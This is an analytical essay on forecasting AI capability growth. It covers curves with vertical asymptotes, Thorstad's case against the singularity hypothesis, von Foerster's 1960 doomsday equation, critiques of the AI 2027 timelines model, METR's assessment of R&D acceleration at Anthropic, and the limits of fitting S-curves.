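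If successive loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on, the durations add up to infinity, so there is no asymptote even if every loop multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A, the durations add up to about 101 months while the gains add up to infinity, so A reaches infinity in a finite time. To follow this curve, a physical process would have to complete more than 10^29 loops in the first half of that time.

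The doubling time can't substitute for the generation time, because it depends on both how long a loop takes and how large its gain is. If every loop takes six months and the gains get larger and larger, the doubling time falls towards zero, but the capability curve has no vertical asymptote. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, since the capability curve doesn't show them.

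A simplified version of Solomonoff's 1985 argument, which Ord also presents, shows how a minimum generation time changes growth. AI systems do the research that speeds up computers, and they run on those computers. Each time computing speed doubles, the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 24 months, 12, 6, 3 and so on, which add up to 48 months. If no doubling can take less than one month, because somebody has to manufacture the chips, the doublings eventually take one month each, and growth becomes exponential, with no asymptote.

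| Level | Month reached with no minimum | Month reached with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 128 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| about 1 million | two minutes before month 48 | 61.5 |

With the minimum, the level is only 64 at month 47.5, and from then on it grows exponentially, doubling every month. The two columns are identical until month 46.5, so someone fitting a curve to the data up to that point would have had excellent grounds for predicting infinity at month 48. They could not have known from the data that the growth pattern would change six weeks before that date. But the minimum delays the millionfold level by little more than a year, so a forecaster who ignored the infinity and still expected enormous growth soon after month 48 would have been right.

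Ord expects growth in a real intelligence explosion to follow a rough sequence, starting as an exponential while people do the research and becoming superexponential as automation shortens the improvement loop. Once the loop is as short as it can get, growth settles into a faster exponential, and eventually it levels off. Some loops are already very short, such as an AI agent rewriting its own scaffolding (the software around the model) in seconds, but these change only a small part of the system and probably run out of improvements quickly. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades.

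### What an asymptote date tells a forecaster

Ord doubts that anyone who works with these models expects the quantity being modeled to reach infinity. Physicists often find infinities in their equations and take them as a sign that the equations stop applying before that point. Ord reads t* the same way, as a date by which some factor missing from the model must have taken over. The formula doesn't specify what that factor will be or how long before t* it will take over.

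Solomonoff took this view in 1985. The article's equations are a little different from the simplified version. The cost of computing halves every four years while people do all the research, falls faster once AI researchers join in, and halves every two years by the time they match the human computer-science community. Any positive rate of spending leads to infinity. It takes 4.6 years if each year's spending would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the initial price, and 21.5 years at a hundredth of that spending. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He therefore forecast that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold over the 11 years that a middling level of spending would take to reach infinity. It is sensible to use a curve with an asymptote this way, relying on the part of the climb where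 its assumptions might hold and discarding the end.

The part of the curve where the equation is accurate can cover most of the growth. With r = 1.2, the level passes a thousand after 5.4 years and a million after 6.8. If a physical or financial limit stopped the process at a million, the equation would have been accurate until five months before its asymptote.

Some curves reach infinity only because of the measure chosen. Suppose a system makes 0.1 errors an hour and the rate falls by 0.01 every month. The average time between errors rises from 10 hours to 20 after five months and 100 after nine. After ten months the error rate is zero and the average time between errors is infinite, even though the system has improved at a constant rate. Ord notes that METR's time horizon is somewhat like this measure. An infinite horizon would mean that a model completes METR's kind of task with perfect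 reliability at any length, but the model could still be worse than people at other things.

Taking logarithms neither creates nor removes an asymptote, because if either A or log A reaches infinity on some date, so does the other. But it often changes whether growth counts as superexponential, which is a difficulty for the ECI.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

So far we have assumed that returns keep accelerating for long enough to matter. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In a well-known model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers such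 claims extraordinary and finds the evidence for them thin.

One reply in the discussion under *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* points out that the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over the very long run, so further acceleration would be unremarkable. Thorstad's paper notes that world population also grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and that demographers now expect it to level off. Acceleration is common enough in history that it doesn't deserve a tiny prior probability, but these precedents give no reason to expect it to continue through many more orders of magnitude.

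Thorstad's objection to projecting from a short stretch of the curve is harder to answer. The philosopher David Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person to support the idea that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that the comparison covers only one moment early in computing, before researchers had used up the easy ideas. Ord's mathematics supports this objection because the blow-up condition depends on returns all the way to infinity, so no finite set of measurements can establish it, although none can rule it out either.

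Thorstad's argument from fishing-out is weaker than it first appears, because Jones's equation already includes the effect and only its size matters. There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. For each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad's main example from computing is Moore's law, which continued from 1971 to 2014 while research productivity fell 18-fold, so research effort had to rise about 18-fold to keep the growth rate steady. Doubling every two years over that period multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. For the growth rate to stay constant in Jones's equation, L^λ must rise in step with A^β, so β/λ is log(18)/log(3,000,000), or about 0.19. If AI could do all the work that went into chip research, the exponent r would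 be 1 + 0.81λ. That is above 1 for any positive λ, so the decline Thorstad cites would be far too small to prevent superexponential growth.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks addresses that "if". If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Chip research also used a great deal of capital, which AI labour may not be able to replace. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a similar worry about the compute needed for AI experiments. It finds that an explosion requires compute and labour to be good substitutes, and self-improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas. Its baseline estimate is that compute and labour are good substitutes, which counts against Thorstad. That estimate may not hold if the most informative experiments are very large,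 because extra researchers can't replace them.

Even if a bottleneck limits the speed-up to tenfold, there is still a lot of change to forecast. Ord points out that research running ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve. In a related argument, *Rebooting the Singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend.

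Thorstad also argues that exponentially more computing has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, and that computers are clearly not 33 million times more intelligent than they were in 1972, although the best chips have 33 million times as many transistors. Part of this argument depends on the scale used to measure performance. The Elo ratings used for chess and Go are logarithmic, as Ord notes, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invited defenders to name a measure of performance that shows consistent exponential growth. A year later METR published one, the time horizon, which had grown not much more slowly than training compute.

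The choice of scale can't remove an asymptote, but it matters a lot if growth stops at a finite level. A millionfold gain in efficiency is six steps on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and if intelligence rises with the number of steps, the final machines might be less remarkable than we'd expect from the curve. One commenter on the digest replied that the best argument for an explosion doesn't need a measure of intelligence. If the price of a year of research keeps falling fast enough, total research can grow hyperbolically, and the world would have vastly more intellectual labour from AI than from people, however clever each system was.

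The same discussion turned to why growth has to be "sustained". Someone defending the paper replied that without this condition the result would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history comparable to crossing the edge of a black hole. The questioner answered that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents in the world, and that a few days of explosive growth might be enough to cause it. Thorstad's objections most weaken forecasts of machines many orders of magnitude beyond people, because growth could stall at each additional order of magnitude. They weaken forecasts that AI will overtake people at most kinds of work much less, because that needs no sustained acceleration.

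## Forecasts that dated the vertical: population in 1960 and AI since 2025

The most famous forecast of a vertical asymptote was that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, so we can compare the curve with actual population all the way up to it. Since 2025, forecasters have also predicted dates when similar curves for AI would go vertical, and some of those dates have passed too.

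### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, published the population forecast in the journal *Science*. They worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and they started by rejecting a common assumption about populations. Biologists usually supposed that crowding slows growth, which gives an S-curve and describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes quite well. People, they argued, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at protecting itself and improving its living conditions. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population:

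dN/dt = a0 × N^(1 + 1/k)

N is the population, and a0 and k are constants to estimate from data. This is the growth equation with an exponent above 1, so it has an asymptote for any positive k. Its solution is

N = K / (t0 − t)^k

where K sets the scale and t0 is the date of infinity, which they called doomsday.

They searched the literature for estimates of world population, threw out those that seemed to copy one another, and kept 24, running from the time of Christ to 1958. (They left 1958 itself out of the calculation.) A least-squares fit gave

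N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7%, over a period that included several technological revolutions. The error on t0 was 5.5 years either way, so the fit put the asymptote between May 2021 and May 2032. That 11-year range is too wide to identify a day, though the decimal .87 does correspond to 13 November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact date was a joke.

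Because k is so close to 1, the population doubles whenever the time left before t0 halves. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next three doublings were due around 1994, 2010 and 2019. Von Foerster and colleagues thought this a modest extrapolation, since it went only 4% beyond the last observation. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same formula and the evidence of his time to predict t0 to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

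The 4% is misleading because it measures the extrapolation in years. The formula's population doubles nearly five times between the year 0 and 1958, then has to double infinitely many times in the remaining 68 years, so nearly all of the growth in the forecast lay outside the data.

The table compares the formula with what happened. It also shows a plain exponential that starts from the formula's 1960 level and keeps its 1960 growth rate of 1.5% a year.

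| Start of year | Doomsday formula | Plain exponential | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 5.0 billion | about 6.1 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 7.3 billion | about 8.2 billion |

In 2000 the hyperbola was still the better forecast, about 13% too high, while the exponential was 17% too low. By 2025 the hyperbola gave nearly twelve times the actual population, while the exponential was 11% too low. The error band doesn't account for the miss, because moving the asymptote to 2032 and leaving the other numbers unchanged still gives about 25 billion people in 2025.

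### Why the fit held for decades and then failed

Population follows a hyperbola only if its growth rate keeps rising. In the doomsday formula, the annual rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.5% in 1960, 3% in 1994 and 53% at the start of 2025. Humans can't reproduce fast enough to reach the last figure, even if nobody dies. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5% by the mid-1990s.

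The problem took much longer to show in the total population. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. Both can be right, because population grew faster than the formula required in the 1960s and built up a lead, which it then lost over the next two decades. By 1994 the real growth rate was half of what the formula needed, and a demographer who had compared growth rates instead of totals would have seen the two diverge by about 1980. The same check can be applied to AI, where a doubling time that stops shrinking would be evidence against an asymptote long before the level falls behind the forecast.

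Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Cohen complains that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children", but this is only partly fair. Von Foerster and colleagues ended their paper by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate and reducing the average family to just over two children. They discussed legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, and expected the task to be extraordinarily difficult. They did not foresee that much of the world would move towards small families without anyone designing such a mechanism.

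They were at least partly joking about the rest. Their target was a quarrel between optimists, who trusted technology to feed any number of people, and pessimists, who expected famine. They sided with the optimists on food but concluded that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" instead. TIME reported this as the latest warning that humanity was about to go extinct. The complexity researcher Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, disagrees with that reading. He writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the aim was to show, tongue in cheek, that population could not be treated as stationary and that people should act before the planet's limits did it for them. The 1960 paper's subtitle supports Rocha, since it makes the infinity conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. That conditional statement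 was true, but it didn't help readers judge whether the condition would hold.

### A hyperbola through METR's time horizons

In 2025, soon after METR measured GPT-5, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* proposed the same kind of curve for AI:

H = A / (tc − t)^q

H is the time horizon, A sets the scale and tc is the date when H becomes infinite. The idea came from physics, where some quantities grow without limit as a material approaches a critical point, and q describes how abruptly they grow. The population formula is the case where q is about 1.

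The post's date for infinity depended almost entirely on q:

| q | Time horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The fit improved as q rose, so it was no reason to stop at any of these rows. The author stopped at q = 3 because exponents of this kind are usually near 1 in physics, and because for larger q the curve takes more than a few months to go from month-long tasks to infinity, which seemed too slow. The date for q = 3 was two days after von Foerster's, a coincidence the author enjoyed.

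The main evidence for the hyperbola was that its squared error was only a third as large as an exponential's. A reader then found from the code that the author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves, but the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared their errors in ordinary units. This matters a great deal because the horizons run from seconds to hours. In ordinary units, predicting one hour for a model with a two-hour horizon is an error of an hour, while predicting 20 seconds for a model with a two-second horizon is an error of only 18 seconds, even though the prediction is ten times too high. A curve fitted in those units will therefore follow the newest models closely and can nearly ignore the oldest. A curve fitted to logarithms gives a tenfold miss the same weight at any horizon, so it gives up some accuracy on the newest models and was bound to look worse when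 the errors were measured in hours.

When the critic fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential fit better, with a total error of 0.107 against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The hyperbola did much worse when both were fitted to the logarithms of the horizons. The author agreed at once and put a correction at the top of the post, but maintained that the physical motivation was still sound. All the dates the author considered plausible have since passed, and METR still measures finite horizons.

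### The shrinking doubling time in AI 2027

A more influential model, the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, also contained an asymptote, though few readers would have noticed it. *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The separate timelines model supported the choice of year by estimating when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

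One of its two methods extended METR's trend, using the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while another, Nikola Jurkovic, thought a month and a half would be enough. They gave somewhat under half of the probability to exponential growth and a similar share to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

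The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on. If α is the reduction (0.1 here) and T0 the first doubling time, the total time for all of them is T0/α, or 45 months. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the formula for the curve, which the model's write-up didn't give. With these numbers it comes to

H(t) = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58

with t in months. This is another power law with an asymptote, like the one in the hyperbola post but with a q of 6.58. For dates after the asymptote it produces complex numbers. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, tried 2030 and got a time horizon that was partly imaginary.

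The sum T0/α doesn't contain the starting horizon, so the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on it. titotal points out that you could start with a horizon of one nanosecond, require a horizon of a trillion years for a superhuman coder, and still get one before the end of 2029. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the actual simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026. The median, which includes the slower exponential runs, was 2035. On the central superexponential curve, a horizon that starts at 15 nanoseconds takes about 44 months to reach 15 minutes and then one more month to reach infinity.

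This property fits badly with the reasoning behind the curve, even if nobody proposed starting from nanoseconds and any power law has it once we fix its current doubling time. The forecasters thought doublings would get easier because long tasks need few skills that slightly shorter ones don't. If so, the doubling time should depend on how long the tasks already are. In the formula, it depends only on how many doublings have happened since the simulation began, so the tenth doubling is equally fast whether the simulation starts with tasks that take minutes or nanoseconds.

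titotal also objected that the 10% had no uncertainty attached, although it matters as much as anything in the model. The following table shows how long the basic curve takes to reach each forecaster's threshold, counting 2,000 working hours to a year. It leaves out the model's further adjustment for AI speeding up research.

| Reduction per doubling | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to infinity |
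|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

For Lifland's threshold, the assumed 10% halves the wait. The table shows that the shape of the curve shortens the wait substantially before either threshold is reached, even though the infinity it produces lies beyond both. titotal accepts that a curve can be useful before its asymptote, and the model did switch to a different method once a superhuman coder arrived, but these points aren't enough to defend the forecast.

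### The reply, and a model without the time horizon

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded several errors, and the group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. A bug in the code for AI's effect on research speed had made the median forecast for a superhuman coder nine months earlier. Fixing this and the other problems moved the median under Lifland's settings for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

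The group defended its view of the curve's shape, and said it should have put more weight on superexponential growth than the original 45%. Its main argument starts from the definition of a task's length as the time the task takes a person. By that definition, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of compute, adjusted for better algorithms, then the horizon must reach infinity at that amount, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite point. The group also argued that later doublings should be easier, because 1,000-year and 2,000-year tasks would require much the same planning skills, while one-minute and two-minute tasks might not.

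I think the first argument is right about the measure, as AI Futures Project defines it. But as in Ord's error-rate example, the measure can become infinite without any sudden change in the system, so the argument is little help in predicting dates. It would still hold if horizons doubled at a constant rate for another decade and shot up only at the end. The 10% needs separate support, and titotal's doubts about it still apply. Language models learn from examples, and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones, so long tasks could just as well be harder to learn.

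By August 2026 the group had largely come to think that time horizons were a poor basis for forecasting a date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list two "huge weaknesses": nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and forecasters disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding.

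If programmers work twice as fast with AI as without it, their speed-up, or uplift, is 2. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that can grow exponentially from a small start is the uplift minus one. The forecaster chooses its current value, its doubling time and the uplift at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. That last milestone is called an automated coder. The number of months until it arrives is

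doubling time × log2((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's central values were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The calculation finds when an exponential crosses a fixed level and involves no asymptote, so errors in the inputs have a limited effect on the date. Raising the target to 32, the value the group's full model implies, adds less than four months.

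The current uplift is harder to estimate. Staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study of software developers found between 1.04 and 1.2, and starting from 1.2 would push the date back to spring 2029. METR's figure is probably too low. METR (2026) explains that developers who expected large benefits from AI were reluctant to join a study in which they might have to work without it, and that they held back the tasks where it would help most. The staff survey could easily be too high. METR (2026) wrote that the survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing, and people's poor judgment of their own speed-up.

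Lifland and colleagues based their doubling time on the same kind of survey. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months, or every 3.5 after a correction for one unusually strong model. They argue that exaggeration by the staff wouldn't affect the trend much unless it had been getting worse. That holds if people always overstate the extra speed by the same factor, but the starting value is so small that other mistakes matter. If the true uplift was initially 1.5 instead of 1.25, the extra speed doubled 2.6 times over the seven months, not 3.6. Kokotajlo's five months is a compromise between the survey and the views of colleagues who thought growth was slower.

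The three authors' August forecasts for an automated coder were far apart, especially at the slow end:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All of them assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed. Kokotajlo's dates were similar across methods based on uplift, company revenue and time horizons, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is mild support at best, since the same person chose the inputs to all three.

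### METR's assessment of Anthropic and the move to 2027

Less than three months later, a report made even the fastest of these forecasts seem slow to the people who made them. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR took no payment for this work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

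METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

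METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. Other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the most important part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, and disclosing the redactions makes the report more credible. But METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were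 low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The public evidence is more ambiguous than the headline. Including models from all developers reduces the speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The first would mean part of the acceleration is an illusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that Anthropic's released models could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. Only the scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

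The AI Futures Project responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone (1 plus four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 1.7). They estimated that this put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August they had judged progress to be at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

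All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder, for which Lifland's median in August was 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

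They reached the new date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste (judgement about which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
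| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The method in the last row is the most similar to August's coding method, and it gives the latest date. Several of the other rows depend on METR's estimate of the speed-up or on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The first row deserves particular caution because its date comes from the few simulated futures that matched the observed speed-up, which was very unlikely under the model. Discarding the rest is a good way to update the model if it was right about how AI research works and only some of its settings were wrong. If its structure was wrong, the remaining futures could be the ones with the most extreme settings. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulated futures to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

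The forecast also depends on where in METR's range the true figure lies. At the bottom, with progress 1.3 times as fast and AI responsible for 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.24. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, so the low end would have surprised hardly anyone, while the middle of the range led a whole group to shorten its timelines by years. These forecasters seem right to have done so, but I am less confident in 2027 than they are, because their dates have shifted by at least two years twice since April 2025, first because of errors in a model and then because of one report.

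### Curves and mechanisms

The doomsday paper proposed a cause for the growth it fitted, which was that larger populations cooperate better and so grow faster. Its weakness was that the only evidence for this came from the population totals that the formula was meant to explain. Von Foerster and colleagues did not look separately at births and deaths, or ask whether more cooperative societies had more surviving children. A mechanism adds something to a fitted curve when we can measure its parts separately, because we can then find that one part is wrong even while the total still matches the forecast.

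The hyperbola fitted to METR's data had no mechanism in this sense, only an analogy with physics. *AI 2027* supported its superexponential curve with an argument about why long tasks might get easier, but nobody had measured the effect, and the 10% was a guess. The speed-up extrapolation of August 2026 is also a fitted curve, but it is safer because it measures something close to the outcome of interest and doesn't require any quantity to become infinite.

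Parts of recursive self-improvement can be measured. AI has to make researchers faster, faster researchers have to produce better software despite limited compute for experiments, and the better software has to speed up research again. Cotra works backwards through the first two steps from METR's finding. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's figures. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimated labour speedup to about 10 because several months of faster progress have also used up the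 easier ideas.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This provides a check of one part of the mechanism against another, which the doomsday paper never had. The check is weak, given what METR has said about such self-reports, and squaring assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour accounted for only a third of the progress, researchers would have to work 8 to 27 times as fast.

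The full AI Futures Model also has a mechanism. It represents the automation of coding, the quality of research judgement and the training of new models separately. Its prediction for an intermediate quantity, the speed-up due to AI in November 2026, was much too low. This failure was better than the doomsday formula's because the forecasters discovered it while they could still change the model. They have several possible explanations for the error but have not settled on one.

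There is little public evidence about the last part of the loop, which is the part that would make the curve go vertical. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Progress at twice the old rate could mean that the loop has started to compound, or that there was a single step up to a faster steady pace. The next few AECI scores should help distinguish these. If the loop is compounding, Anthropic's models should improve at clearly more than twice the old rate in the first half of 2027. Another six months at about twice the old rate would look more like the single break in training compute around 2010.

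## When a steep curve bends: S-curves, money, chips and power

A steep trend can also slow, as population growth did after the 1960s. AI's curves will certainly slow at some point, because nothing physical can keep doubling forever. It is hard to predict when, and fitting a curve with a built-in ceiling helps less than one might expect.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

The standard model of growth that slows is the logistic curve, the best-known S-curve. Its equation is

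dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L)

Here y is the growing quantity, k is its early growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is exponential. When y reaches half of L, growth in absolute terms is at its fastest. This is the inflection point, and from there the curve flattens towards the ceiling. Starting from y0, the solution is

y(t) = L / (1 + (L/y0 − 1) × e^(−kt))

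The table shows two of these curves. Both start at 1 and grow at the same early rate, but one has a ceiling a hundred times higher than the other.

| Early doubling times elapsed | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 | 128 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 13 | 891 | 7,570 | 8,192 |
| 17 | 992 | 56,700 | 131,000 |

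After seven doubling times, the two S-curves are only 12% apart. METR's usual margin of error for a single model is a factor of two, and the curves don't differ by that much until the lower one has passed its inflection point.

Growth rates give an earlier warning, but not by much. When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is 10% lower than at the start, so a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 4.0. METR's January estimate of the doubling time was too uncertain to reveal a change of that size. A 27-hour time horizon could therefore already be a tenth of a 270-hour ceiling, and the data would not show it. The date of the inflection point is less uncertain than the height of the ceiling, because a ceiling a hundred times higher delays the inflection point by only 6.6 doublings, or two years at the current pace.

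All this assumes that the process is logistic, and it may not be. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of S-curves that grow as perfect exponentials up to half their ceiling and then slow down. Below that point, even an unlimited number of perfect measurements couldn't distinguish one ceiling from another. The paper also simulates two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differs from the rest in immunity and incubation period. The two simulations used quite different settings, but their case counts matched for 18 days before diverging sharply.

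Fitted S-curves also tend to level off too early and too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits usually put the inflection point close to the date of the forecast, and that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, explains that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, and recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), measurements from the early and middle stages of logistic growth were consistent with an extremely wide range of ceilings.

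A close fit to past data doesn't make a forecast reliable. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases from March 2020. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, but the projections still depended heavily on the last data point. Forecasters have also struggled to date the peak of oil production, even though they knew that oil is finite. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that global production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many others have since predicted an imminent peak, but production was still rising when Sandberg and colleagues wrote.

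METR says it does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons partly because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. It adds that it has seen no evidence of the growth slowing.

### An S-curve through METR's time horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve anyway, using METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR's original paper had also considered an S-curve, with an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

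That date implies a low ceiling. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, came out two months after the inflection point, so it should already have been more than halfway to the ceiling. If the curve passes close to GPT-5, the ceiling is below about four and a half hours.

Their second model separates a system's base ability from what it gains by reasoning at length:

horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

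Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over release dates, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. The constants γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. The fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens.

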